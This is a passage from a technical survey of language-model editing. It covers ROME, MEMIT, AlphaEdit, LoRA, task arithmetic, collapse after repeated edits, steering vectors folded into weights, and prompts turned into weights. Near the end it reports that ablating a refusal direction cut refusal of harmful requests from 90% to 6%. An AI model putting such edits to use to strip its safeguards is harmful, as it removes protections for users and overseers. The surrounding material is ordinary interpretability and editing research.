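C₀ is an estimate of KKᵀ for the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much those keys count. In the small example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the key (1, 0) returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one. The side effect is also halved, so (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.3, 1.1). Reducing the constant brings the result closer to ROME's.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less harm. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the change needed in the residual stream after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of that change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Because editing one layer alters the inputs to the next, MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step.

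The table shows the results of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The first three columns are percentages. Fluency measures how varied the generated text is, and falls when the model repeats itself.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
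| MEMIT, all edits together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

A model that chose at random between the old and new answers would score 50% on all three percentages, so almost nothing of either answer remained in the model after ROME's edits. ROME worked well up to 10 edits and began to fail at 32. MEMIT's result was a large advance in 2022, but it came from a single joint update that took over seven hours. An operator who wants to correct facts as they change has to edit a model that already contains earlier edits.

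### AlphaEdit: leaving chosen keys alone

MEMIT lets new facts compete with old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead allowed only updates that have no effect on a chosen set of old keys K₀. They multiply the update by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Suppose the operator wants to protect (0.6, 0.8) in the small example. The projection removes the part of the row (1, 0) that lies along (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.64, −0.48). After rescaling, so that the edit still has its full effect, the new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It returns (0, 1) for (1, 0), as intended, and still returns (0.6, 0.8) for (0.6, 0.8). It now returns (0.75, 0.25) for the unprotected key (0, 1). ROME's formula approaches the same matrix as C puts more weight on (0.6, 0.8). Protecting (0, 1) as well would make any edit impossible, because the two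 protected keys would leave no free direction.

A real MLP has thousands of directions. Fang and colleagues collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and computed the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions ranked by how much the keys use them. They let edits use only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the protection is approximate in practice. For a series of edits, they added a penalty for disturbing the keys of earlier edits, K_p, which gives the update

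Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on generality, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. AlphaEdit's specificity still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof covers keys in the protected set, so the model's output for a neighbouring subject can still change if that subject's key lies partly outside the set.

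### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning needs no key, no target value and no theory of where facts are. The operator supplies example text, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to make that text more probable:

W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the examples low probability, and η is the step size. A token whose input to a layer is h contributes ghᵀ to the gradient for that layer's weights, where g lists the rate at which the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. One token's step is therefore a column times a row, as in ROME, but the row is hᵀ, without the C⁻¹ that steers ROME's change away from common inputs. Operators limit side effects in other ways, such as taking smaller steps or mixing ordinary text in with the examples. Over many tokens, the steps add up to an update that can have any rank.

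Fine-tuning did badly in the 2022 comparisons. When Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on a CounterFact statement, efficacy was 100%, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Capping the change to each weight raised specificity to 78.6% but cut generality from 96.6% to 47.9%. Because these tests deliberately used only one layer and one short statement, they are weak evidence about training on thousands of varied documents, as in synthetic document finetuning.

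LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of its two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. With r = 1, B = (−1, 1) and A = (1, 0), LoRA would produce the same edited matrix as ROME did in the first example. ROME computes these numbers from one key and one value, whereas LoRA adjusts them, usually in many layers at once, until the model's output fits the examples.

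The low rank limits how many directions the update can use, but not its size. A rank-8 update has no effect on an input at right angles to all eight rows of A, though few real inputs are. After training, the operator can add BA to W, so the model runs as fast as before. Keeping BA separate takes a little extra computation but makes the change easy to remove.

### Task arithmetic

Once someone has fine-tuned a model, the change itself can be reused. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea of subtracting the original weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights θ₁ to get a task vector, τ = θ₁ − θ₀. An operator can add several task vectors to the original model to combine skills, or subtract one to weaken a behaviour:

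θ′ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂  or  θ′ = θ₀ − ατ

The operator chooses each strength α. To make a model less toxic, for example, the operator fine-tunes a copy on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, subtracting with α = 1 sets that weight to 0.42. This requires no further training, and the new model is no larger or slower than the old one. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists uses of subtraction to reduce untruthful answers, toxicity, social bias and hallucination.

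It isn't obvious that training in reverse should produce the opposite behaviour. One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the change:

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + τ·∇f(θ₀)

In that case, the effects of two task vectors would add, and subtracting one would reverse its effect. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this on CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text, by replacing each model with its linear approximation. Adding task vectors gave clearly lower accuracy in the approximations than in the real models, so the linear part can't be the whole explanation. Subtraction, however, worked better in the approximations.

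Task vectors can also interfere with one another. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that addition depends on the vectors being nearly at right angles, and that their interactions can produce behaviour a linear model would not predict. Tests of subtraction allow for some damage to other tasks. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports the lowest accuracy reached on the unwanted task while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task. A model can therefore score well despite losing up to 5% of its performance on the control task, and possibly more on tasks that nobody measured.

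### What repeated edits do to general ability

The first ROME example left the key (0.6, 0.8) with the wrong output. Suppose the operator repairs this with a second ROME edit, again with C equal to the identity. The key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.6, 0.8) again, but (1, 0) now returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so the repair has undone about a third of the first edit. Solving for both keys together avoids this problem and gives the matrix from the AlphaEdit example. Over thousands of successive edits, such errors accumulate and affect text unrelated to any of the edited facts.

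*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow decline followed by a sudden collapse. GPT-J forgot about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but MEMIT's specificity also declined continuously. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, measured the effect on general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Llama2-7B kept its scores for fewer than 20 edits with most methods, and for hundreds with only a few. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or the related method PMET, the models replied to every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

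AlphaEdit works for more edits, but not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original efficacy, generality and specificity scores at 2,000 edits and continued to 10,000. General ability held up until about 3,000 edits. By 10,000, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension with yes/no questions, had fallen from over 0.8 to under 0.1. The model also became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits.

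One of Suresh and Hariharan's results is hard to explain. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48–49% in all four models tested, no better than chance. After 10,000, it was 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama3-8B. Further edits are unlikely to repair a broken model, so the measurement at 5,000 may be wrong, a possibility they leave open for GPT-J. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and could not tell whether AlphaEdit itself or a fault in its published code was the cause.

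How well the method works also depends on the model's design. On Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell by only 4 points, but on Gemma2-2B and Phi3-3.8B, efficacy stayed below 50%. Gemma2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit's calculation omits this step, which probably explains the low efficacy on Gemma2.

### Attempts to prevent the damage

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects the collapse to growth in the edited weights. It proves upper limits on the size of the weight matrix after t edits. The limit rises in proportion to t if each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in plain MEMIT, and with the logarithm of t if each edit protects the keys of earlier ones, as in AlphaEdit. If the operator solves for all t edits together, the limit does not rise with t.

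Solving again from scratch after every new fact would be slow and would require storing all the old ones. Liu and colleagues found an update that gives the same result one edit at a time. In simplified form it is

W_new = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here λ is the weight given to new facts, and A is a running total that starts from the keys of the original model and grows by λkkᵀ with each edit. The formula is an instance of recursive least squares, a standard signal-processing technique. The term v − Wk subtracts the current output for k, including what earlier edits contributed, so the new edit adds only the remaining difference. The keys and targets have to come from a saved copy of the original model, because otherwise they would shift as edits accumulated.

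Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one by one. On Llama3-8B, ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit lasted longer in Suresh and Hariharan's experiments, perhaps because they edited in batches of 100, so 2,000 edits took only 20 updates. The table shows results, in percent, for MEMIT with the new update on Qwen3-8B. ZsRE is a dataset of questions with true answers.

| Dataset | Edits | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | MMLU |
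|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| ZsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | 5,000 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 74.5 |
| ZsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

General knowledge held up far better than in any earlier experiment with so many edits. The scoring was also stricter than in 2022, since the new answer had to be the most probable token, not just more probable than the old answer. But specificity on CounterFact was very low. Liu and colleagues define specificity as preserving the original output on unrelated inputs, and by that definition about nine in ten outputs had changed after only 1,000 edits. The results table doesn't include the unedited model, so readers can't tell whether the edits or the scoring caused the low specificity,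 or how much MMLU fell during the first 1,000 edits.

Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the weights also continued to grow, by about a quarter in one of the five edited layers and by 4–12% in the others. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that growth must eventually stop. The exact match with a joint solution holds for edits to a single layer, or to several layers treated independently. It can fail in methods such as the original MEMIT, where an edit to one layer changes the keys of the next.

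Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer a different account of the damage. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces of different sizes. They found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the largest pieces of its weight matrices, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these pieces. Their method, REVIVE, protects the largest pieces during each update. In tests with up to 20,000 edits, it preserved much more of the models' general ability. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update. An orthogonal matrix turns vectors without changing their length, so repeated edits can't increase the overall size of W.

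*EngramEdit* (2026) edits models that have a separate memory of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. It changes only selected vectors in that memory and leaves the MLP matrices alone. A penalty discourages large changes to vectors that many texts use. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests, though it lost more on the one that tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. Most current models have no such memory, so developers would have to build one in before anyone could edit them this way.

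## When a representation edit and a parameter edit are the same

An edit to activations and an edit to weights are the same if they give the same output for every input. A line of algebra proves this for some pairs, but others match only for one token or only while the changes are small.

### Edits that fold into a layer

Take a layer that computes h = Wx + b. Adding a steering vector mv to h has the same effect as changing b to b + mv. Removing a direction v of length 1 replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which equals (I − vvᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting Wx + b for h gives

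(I − vvᵀ)(Wx + b) = (I − vvᵀ)W · x + (I − vvᵀ)b

The operator can therefore multiply W and b by (I − vvᵀ) once and store the results. If v = (0, 1), this matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it sets the second row of W and the second entry of b to zero. The layer's output then has no component along v.

Both cases follow a rule from *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026). An edit folds exactly into a linear layer when it has the form h′ = Mh + c, where the matrix M and vector c are fixed. The new parameters are W′ = MW and b′ = Mb + c. Below, R denotes the matrix written as W in LoReFT's own formula. When applied to the output of a linear layer, representation-editing methods divide as follows.

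| Edit | M | c | Does it fold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a steering vector | I | mv | Yes |
| Removing a direction | I − vvᵀ | 0 | Yes |
| LoReFT | I + U(R − U)ᵀ | Ub | Yes |
| Clamping an SAE feature | none | none | No, because the feature's level is zero for some inputs and rises with others |
| Steering behind a gate | none | none | No, because the gate opens for only some inputs |
| Turning h towards v at fixed length | none | none | No, because the edit depends on the length of h |

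As the table shows, LoReFT's edit depends on the input and still folds. Zhu and Khalili built another such edit by training a probe that scores a concept with a quadratic function of h, then moving each activation in the direction that raises the score fastest. That direction is 2Ph + p, where P and p are the probe's learned matrix and vector, so the edit has the form required for folding. They proved that no smooth probe more complicated than a quadratic gives an edit that folds.

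TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-2-7B answered 41.6% of them truthfully when the quadratic probe's adaptive shift was applied to one attention head, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary difference-of-means vector. Replacing the adaptive shift with its average over the training examples lowered the figure to 38.6%. The probe's advantage over the difference-of-means vector therefore came from adapting to each input, though it was only about two points.

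### Edits to the residual stream

The rule covers activations that come straight out of a linear layer, but operators usually edit the residual stream, which is a sum of many layers' outputs. For a steering vector this makes no difference, since adding mv to one term of a sum adds mv to the total. Adding mv to the stream after layer 15 is the same as adding it to the last bias of layer 15's MLP. But many current models have no such bias, and Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a weight matrix alone cannot supply a constant shift. The operator then has to add a bias to the model or accept an approximation.

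Removing a direction v from a sum gives the same result as removing it from every term. According to Glass and colleagues, the matrices that write to the residual stream are typically the embedding table, the output matrix of each attention part and the second matrix of each MLP. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 65 matrices. Multiplying all of them, and any biases that write to the stream, by (I − vvᵀ) is the same as removing v from the stream at every layer.

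Removing v at layer 15 alone has no equivalent of this kind. The stream passes from one layer to the next without going through any matrix, so there are no weights to hold the edit, as Zhu and Khalili acknowledge. The program has to apply M during every run. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, applying a full matrix M takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token at each edited layer, but removing one direction takes only about 8,000.

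A folded edit also has to apply to every token, because a layer uses the same weights for all of them. An edit that applies only to some tokens therefore has no fixed equivalent in the weights. Activation Addition, for example, adds a vector at one token position, and other edits change the activations only at tokens the model writes, not at those in the user's message. The strength m must be fixed too, because it becomes part of the stored bias, so changing it means storing a new bias.

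### A prompt as a change to the weights

Prompts also act through activations, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a weight change can stand in for a prompt at any one token. Suppose that the attention part of a layer outputs a at some token without the prompt, and a + δ with it. The MLP's first matrix W then receives a + δ instead of a. Provided that a is not zero, let

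Δ = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying Δ by a gives Wδ, and so

(W + Δ)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

The changed matrix gives the same output for a as the original matrix does for a + δ, so the rest of the MLP computes the same thing in both cases.

Δ is a rank-one update, and among all matrices that achieve the match it has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also doesn't change W's output for inputs at right angles to a. The formula is the same as ROME's, with C equal to the identity, a as the key and W(a + δ) as the target value. The only difference is that Δ changes the MLP's first matrix, while ROME changes the second.

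In a real transformer, δ must also be added to the MLP's last bias, because the residual stream also carries the attention output past the MLP, and the layer's output would otherwise lack δ. In each layer, the prompt then corresponds to a rank-one weight change plus a steering vector. Dherin and colleagues tested this on a 10-layer transformer they had trained to infer linear functions from examples. Its outputs with the prompt matched its outputs with changed weights and no prompt to about one part in a million.

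Two other papers extend the proof. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives a rank-one change to the first matrix and a change to the last biases. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves an exact match for Google's Gemma models, whose MLPs rescale their inputs and apply two matrices to them in parallel.

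The weight change Δ is different for each token. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and let the prompt add δ = (0, 1) at every token. For a token with a = (2, 0), Δ has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the changed matrix returns (2, 1), the same output the prompt produces. For a token with a = (0, 2), the prompt would produce (0, 3), but the same changed matrix returns (0, 2) because this input is at right angles to the first. The second token needs a Δ with rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5).

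Dherin and colleagues suggest that steering vectors and rank-one edits work because they act on the mechanism that models use to adapt to a prompt. The theorem is weak support for this because it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, and for designs without attention. As with the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues, a match that exists for every network is little evidence about any particular one. Computing Δ also requires δ, which is known only after running the model with the prompt. An experiment on the linear functions is more informative. The weight changes that corresponded to a prompt full of examples pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

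### Making a prompt permanent

To store a prompt in the weights, an operator needs one change that works for many tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find one in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They take a few example inputs with their answers and run the model on each of them twice, with the instruction and without it. At every layer and token, the difference between the two attention outputs is δ_i, and the output without the instruction is a_i. The best constant approximation to the differences, in the sense of least squares, is their mean. This gives a reason for the common practice of building steering vectors from average differences. The best single matrix is

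Δ = (Σ_i Wδ_i a_iᵀ)(Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹

For the two tokens above, this gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which adds exactly (0, 1) to both. But for a third token with a = (2, 2), it adds (0, 2), twice as much as the prompt would. The formula is MEMIT's without the term for old keys, so it doesn't limit changes to the layer's response to other inputs. Mazzawi and colleagues work through the layers in order and, as in MEMIT, recompute after each change.

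They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B. Its MLPs have no biases to hold the constant vector, so they approximated the vector by fitting a change to the second MLP matrix. The table compares the original model, with the instruction in its prompt, to the edited model without the instruction. The translation scores measure how similar the model's answer is in meaning to the right word.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the weights |
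|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a word from French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a word from Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Rewrite an insulting sentence politely (share still toxic) | 6.7% | 6.22% |
| Name a country's capital | 79% | 47.6% |
| Look up a value in a new list of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic and polite rewriting. The rewritten sentences were as rarely toxic as those from the prompted model, but they kept less of the original meaning, with a similarity score of 62 compared with 68. The drop on capitals is harder to explain, because the model already stores the capitals and only has to learn what to do with a country's name. The constant part of the edit can encode the instruction "give the capital", but retrieving "Paris" for "France" may depend more on how attention combines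 the instruction with the country's name. This is a guess that the experiment does not test.

The result for new facts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Mazzawi and colleagues built the edit from a few question templates, such as one that ends in "equals". With other templates, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% on the list of 32 entries, and from 100% to 83% with four entries. So the edit had high efficacy but poor generality, whereas facts stated in a prompt work with any phrasing the model understands. The edit's specificity is also unclear, because Mazzawi and colleagues do not report how a model with a built-in instruction to add numbers responds when someone mentions three numbers for another reason.

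### Small changes and the skip connection

Fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, and no exact identity turns the result into a steering vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* therefore compares the effects of small changes. Most current models use a gated MLP with three matrices:

MLP(h) = W_d z, where z = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If an operator adds a small vector Δh before the MLP, the output changes by approximately

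W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Small changes to the three matrices alter the output by approximately

(ΔW_d)z + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The bracketed parts have the same form, with W_g Δh in place of ΔW_g h and W_u Δh in place of ΔW_u h. They match only if a single vector Δh makes both pairs equal. ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h each have more entries than Δh, so in general Δh can do this only approximately. The first term, (ΔW_d)z, has no counterpart in steering before the MLP, which leaves W_d unchanged, but steering after the MLP can add this term directly.

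Steering after the MLP still misses changes that reach the residual stream by other routes. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the output of the whole layer. The researchers therefore edited the stream at the end of each layer, where the MLP's output is added to what bypassed the MLP.

The two edits also differ at that point, where the stream is x + F(x), the sum of what bypassed the MLP and what the MLP added. A change to the MLP's last matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, while a linear edit to the stream rescales both together. Suppose x is a single number, F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the desired output is the absolute value of x, which equals 2F(x) − x. Rescaling F(x) gives x + αF(x), which is −1 instead of 1 when x = −1, whatever α is. Rescaling the sum gives β(x + F(x)), which is −β for x = −1 and 2β for x = 1, so it cannot be 1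 for both. An operator who can make both edits can change the weights to give x − 2F(x) and then multiply the stream by −1. In a space with more dimensions, x and F(x) may point in different directions, and a linear edit can then separate them, though it may need very large coefficients.

The experiments edited the stream with a trained rank-8 matrix in every layer. Together, these matrices had about 0.04% as many parameters as the model. On six tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic, the stream edit's average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. LoRA, with about ten times as many trained parameters, did worse than the stream edit in the two one-billion-parameter models. In Qwen3-4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, while the stream edit scored 0.9 below. A steering vector is much less flexible than a matrix, and with just one trained vector per layer,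 the gap to full fine-tuning was 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model.

The researchers also trained both kinds of edit together, which they call joint adaptation. At first this barely helped, because early in training both edits learned to write in the same directions. The researchers then restricted the steering to directions at right angles to those of the LoRA update. The largest gain they report is on yes/no reading questions in Llama-3.2-1B, where accuracy was 84.7% with rank-8 LoRA alone and 88.5% with both edits. But rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more trainable parameters than the two edits together, reached 88.4%. Over nine combinations of model and test, joint adaptation beat rank-16 LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, and lost three times, once by 5 points. The absolute-value example shows that the two edits can express more together than either can alone, but this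 extra freedom helped little on these tests.

### Fine-tuning that amounts to a vector

Some trained weight changes are close to steering vectors, although nothing forced them to be. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines LoRA updates in models that had learned to draw conclusions their training text never stated. The researchers recorded what an update added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly all tasks, the 40 vectors lay almost along one line, even though a matrix can shift different tokens in different directions. The size of the shift could still vary from token to token, so the update was not quite a constant vector.

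The reverse experiment trains only vectors and measures how much of the benefit of fine-tuning they capture. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The vectors improved accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly every pair of model and dataset, and LoRA usually closed any remaining gap. The paper presents this as evidence that the original models could already do the mathematics and that training mostly made them use the ability.

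In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied what such vectors do. The vector in the last layer acted mainly on the first word of the answer, favouring openings such as "To" and "Step". The vector in the second-to-last layer left attention mostly unchanged and raised the scores of words that describe a process. A constant shift can evidently start a model on a worked solution, but it could not teach the model a list of new facts, because each subject requires a different output.

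### Strength and usable output

If vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes are related, they should respond to strength in similar ways. Xu and colleagues tested this by multiplying each kind of change by an adjustable factor m. For each question they wrote two matching answers, A₊ with the target concept and A₋ with its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They then measured two quantities:

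preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Suppose the model gives the favourable review a probability of 0.3 and the unfavourable one 0.1. Preference is then log 3, or 1.10, and utility is log (0.4/0.6), or −0.41. If a stronger edit changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.20, but utility falls to −2.20 because the model now gives 90% of its probability to other text.

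They ran the test on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, changing one layer near the middle of each. For all three kinds of edit, preference rose with strength and then flattened, while utility fell from a peak near m = 0 and then levelled off.

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in utility to strong edits moving activations away from the region where they normally lie, the problem that *Curveball Steering* examines. Curves derived from this explanation fit the measurements closely. This supports the explanation but does not establish it, since other causes of gradual damage could produce curves of the same shape.

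The similarity between the three kinds of edit is also less surprising given how a weight update acts on the layer it changes. Multiplying the update ΔW by m shifts that layer's output by m·ΔWx, so for each input the output moves along a straight line as m varies, just as it does with a steering vector. The main difference is that the direction of the line depends on the input. The measure of utility is imperfect too, because it counts every response except the two prepared answers as a failure, even other good reviews. It may therefore fall when only the model's style changes.

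### From a steering vector to edited components

A steering vector can also serve as a guide to which weights to change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Steer2Edit*. They compute a difference-of-means vector for the attention part and the MLP part of every layer, and then treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component. A component with output matrix W receives the rank-one update

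ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and the edit changes the output only along v̂. The row k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length 1, and it makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component's output along v̂ is already large.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v̂ and the component's output for its average input. If g is positive the component supports the behaviour, and the edit amplifies its contribution. If g is negative the component works against the behaviour, and the edit weakens that contribution. Components with g close to zero stay as they are:

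λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − s, 0) / t

The operator sets s, which decides how many components to leave out, and t, which limits the size of the edits. With s = 0.2 and t = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 0.6, one with g = −0.4 gets λ = −0.4, and one with g = 0.1 is not edited.

Steer2Edit's edit is closer to a translation of removing a vector than of adding one. Multiplying W by (I − v̂v̂ᵀ) to remove v̂ subtracts v̂(Wᵀv̂)ᵀ, which is the same rank-one matrix as Steer2Edit's, up to its strength. Steer2Edit applies a partial removal, or its opposite, with a different amount for each component. It can therefore strengthen or weaken what a component already writes along v̂, but unlike a steering vector, it cannot add v̂ to the output of a component that never wrote along it.

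Choosing components seems to be worth the loss. Sun and colleagues compared the method with three kinds of steering at settings that harmed unrelated tasks equally. On average, it beat the best of the three by 17.2% at resisting attempts to get harmful answers, by 9.8% at preferring true answers and by 12.2% at shortening the model's reasoning. For safety and truthfulness, the method mostly changed a few attention heads, but for shorter reasoning it changed MLP neurons in many layers. That may be why the two methods that steer at a single layer barely shortened the reasoning.

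The comparison somewhat favours Steer2Edit, because it has separate settings for attention heads, neurons and the number of components, and the researchers searched for the best combination. The comparison also changes both the choice of components and whether the edit applies to activations or weights. The identity for removing a direction implies that applying the same edits to each component's output at run time would give the same answers, so the improvement must come from the choice of components.

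### What still differs

Even when two edits give identical outputs, they differ in what an operator can do with them afterwards. If an edit runs as a program, the operator can make it depend on the conversation so far, start it halfway through an answer, vary its strength by user, or apply it only when a condition holds. A weight edit depends on the input only through the activations that enter the changed matrix. It can therefore return a different fact for each subject, which a constant vector cannot do, but the operator cannot make it depend on an arbitrary condition.

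A weight edit stays in the model when someone copies it or trains it further, but its effect on behaviour may fade with further training. Glass and colleagues tested this with a direction v for brief answers. They multiplied the matrices that write to the residual stream by (I + s·vvᵀ), with a strength s for each layer, which amplifies v instead of removing it. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average length of answers to a set of questions fell from 108 tokens to 61. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, the average was 69, but the models differed widely. The three Llama models kept their short answers, Qwen3-14B kept only 29% of the reduction, and SOLAR-10.7B went back to answers as long as before the edit. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset left the effect intact in all five.

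The effect of a second edit, which removed a direction for refusing requests, was less durable. The edit had lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning raised it again to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. Yet across all these experiments, fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of the edit's change to the weights along v, so it must have brought back the old behaviour in another way. Because an edit can stay in the weights while losing much of its effect, checking the weights cannot replace testing the model again.

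An operator can undo a steering vector folded into a bias by subtracting mv, which is almost as easy as undoing one applied during the run. After removing a direction, the operator cannot recover the old weights from the edited ones alone, because (I − vvᵀ) has no inverse. In the example with v = (0, 1), the edit replaced a row of W with zeros, so the operator needs a copy of the old weights to restore it. A partial removal multiplies W by (I − s·vvᵀ) with s below 1, and anyone who knows v and s can reverse it exactly, apart from rounding.

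The two forms also require different kinds of access. To edit activations, an operator must control the software that runs the model every time the model runs. Sun and colleagues note that fast serving systems expect a fixed sequence of computations, so inserting an edit can take extra engineering. To edit weights, the operator needs to change the model file only once, and any standard program can then run the edited model at the original speed. A company that publishes its weights can build an edit into them, but it can't make the people who download them add a steering vector. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use either form, and can give each customer a different vector without storing a separate model. Those customers usually can't access the activations or the weights, so they can influence the model only through the prompt.

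## Number formats, faults and chips: the device level

A company that runs a model on its own servers chooses the chips, the layout of the weights in memory and the number of bits for each weight. A device intervention changes any of these physical or numerical details of how the computation runs. Rounding every weight to save memory is a device intervention, even though it changes the weights, because the operator applies the same rule to all of them, regardless of what each weight does.

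Device interventions give little control over meaning, because no physical location stands for a concept. The same weights can run on different chips, and software may split a matrix over eight chips or four. A memory cell that holds part of a fact about Paris on one machine may hold something unrelated on another. There are also many cells to choose from, since a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits. Anyone who knew which bits to change would have learned this by studying the weights and activations, and could edit those directly.

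### Rounding and unlearning

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. The simplest method rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the same block. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 0.500 to 0.504. On a grid of step 0.05, both values round to 0.500, so the edit has no effect on the rounded weight. A change of 0.004 alters the rounded weight only if the old and new values round to different grid points, as 0.524 and 0.528 do, which happens for about 8% of weights. Fewer bits mean larger steps. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits.

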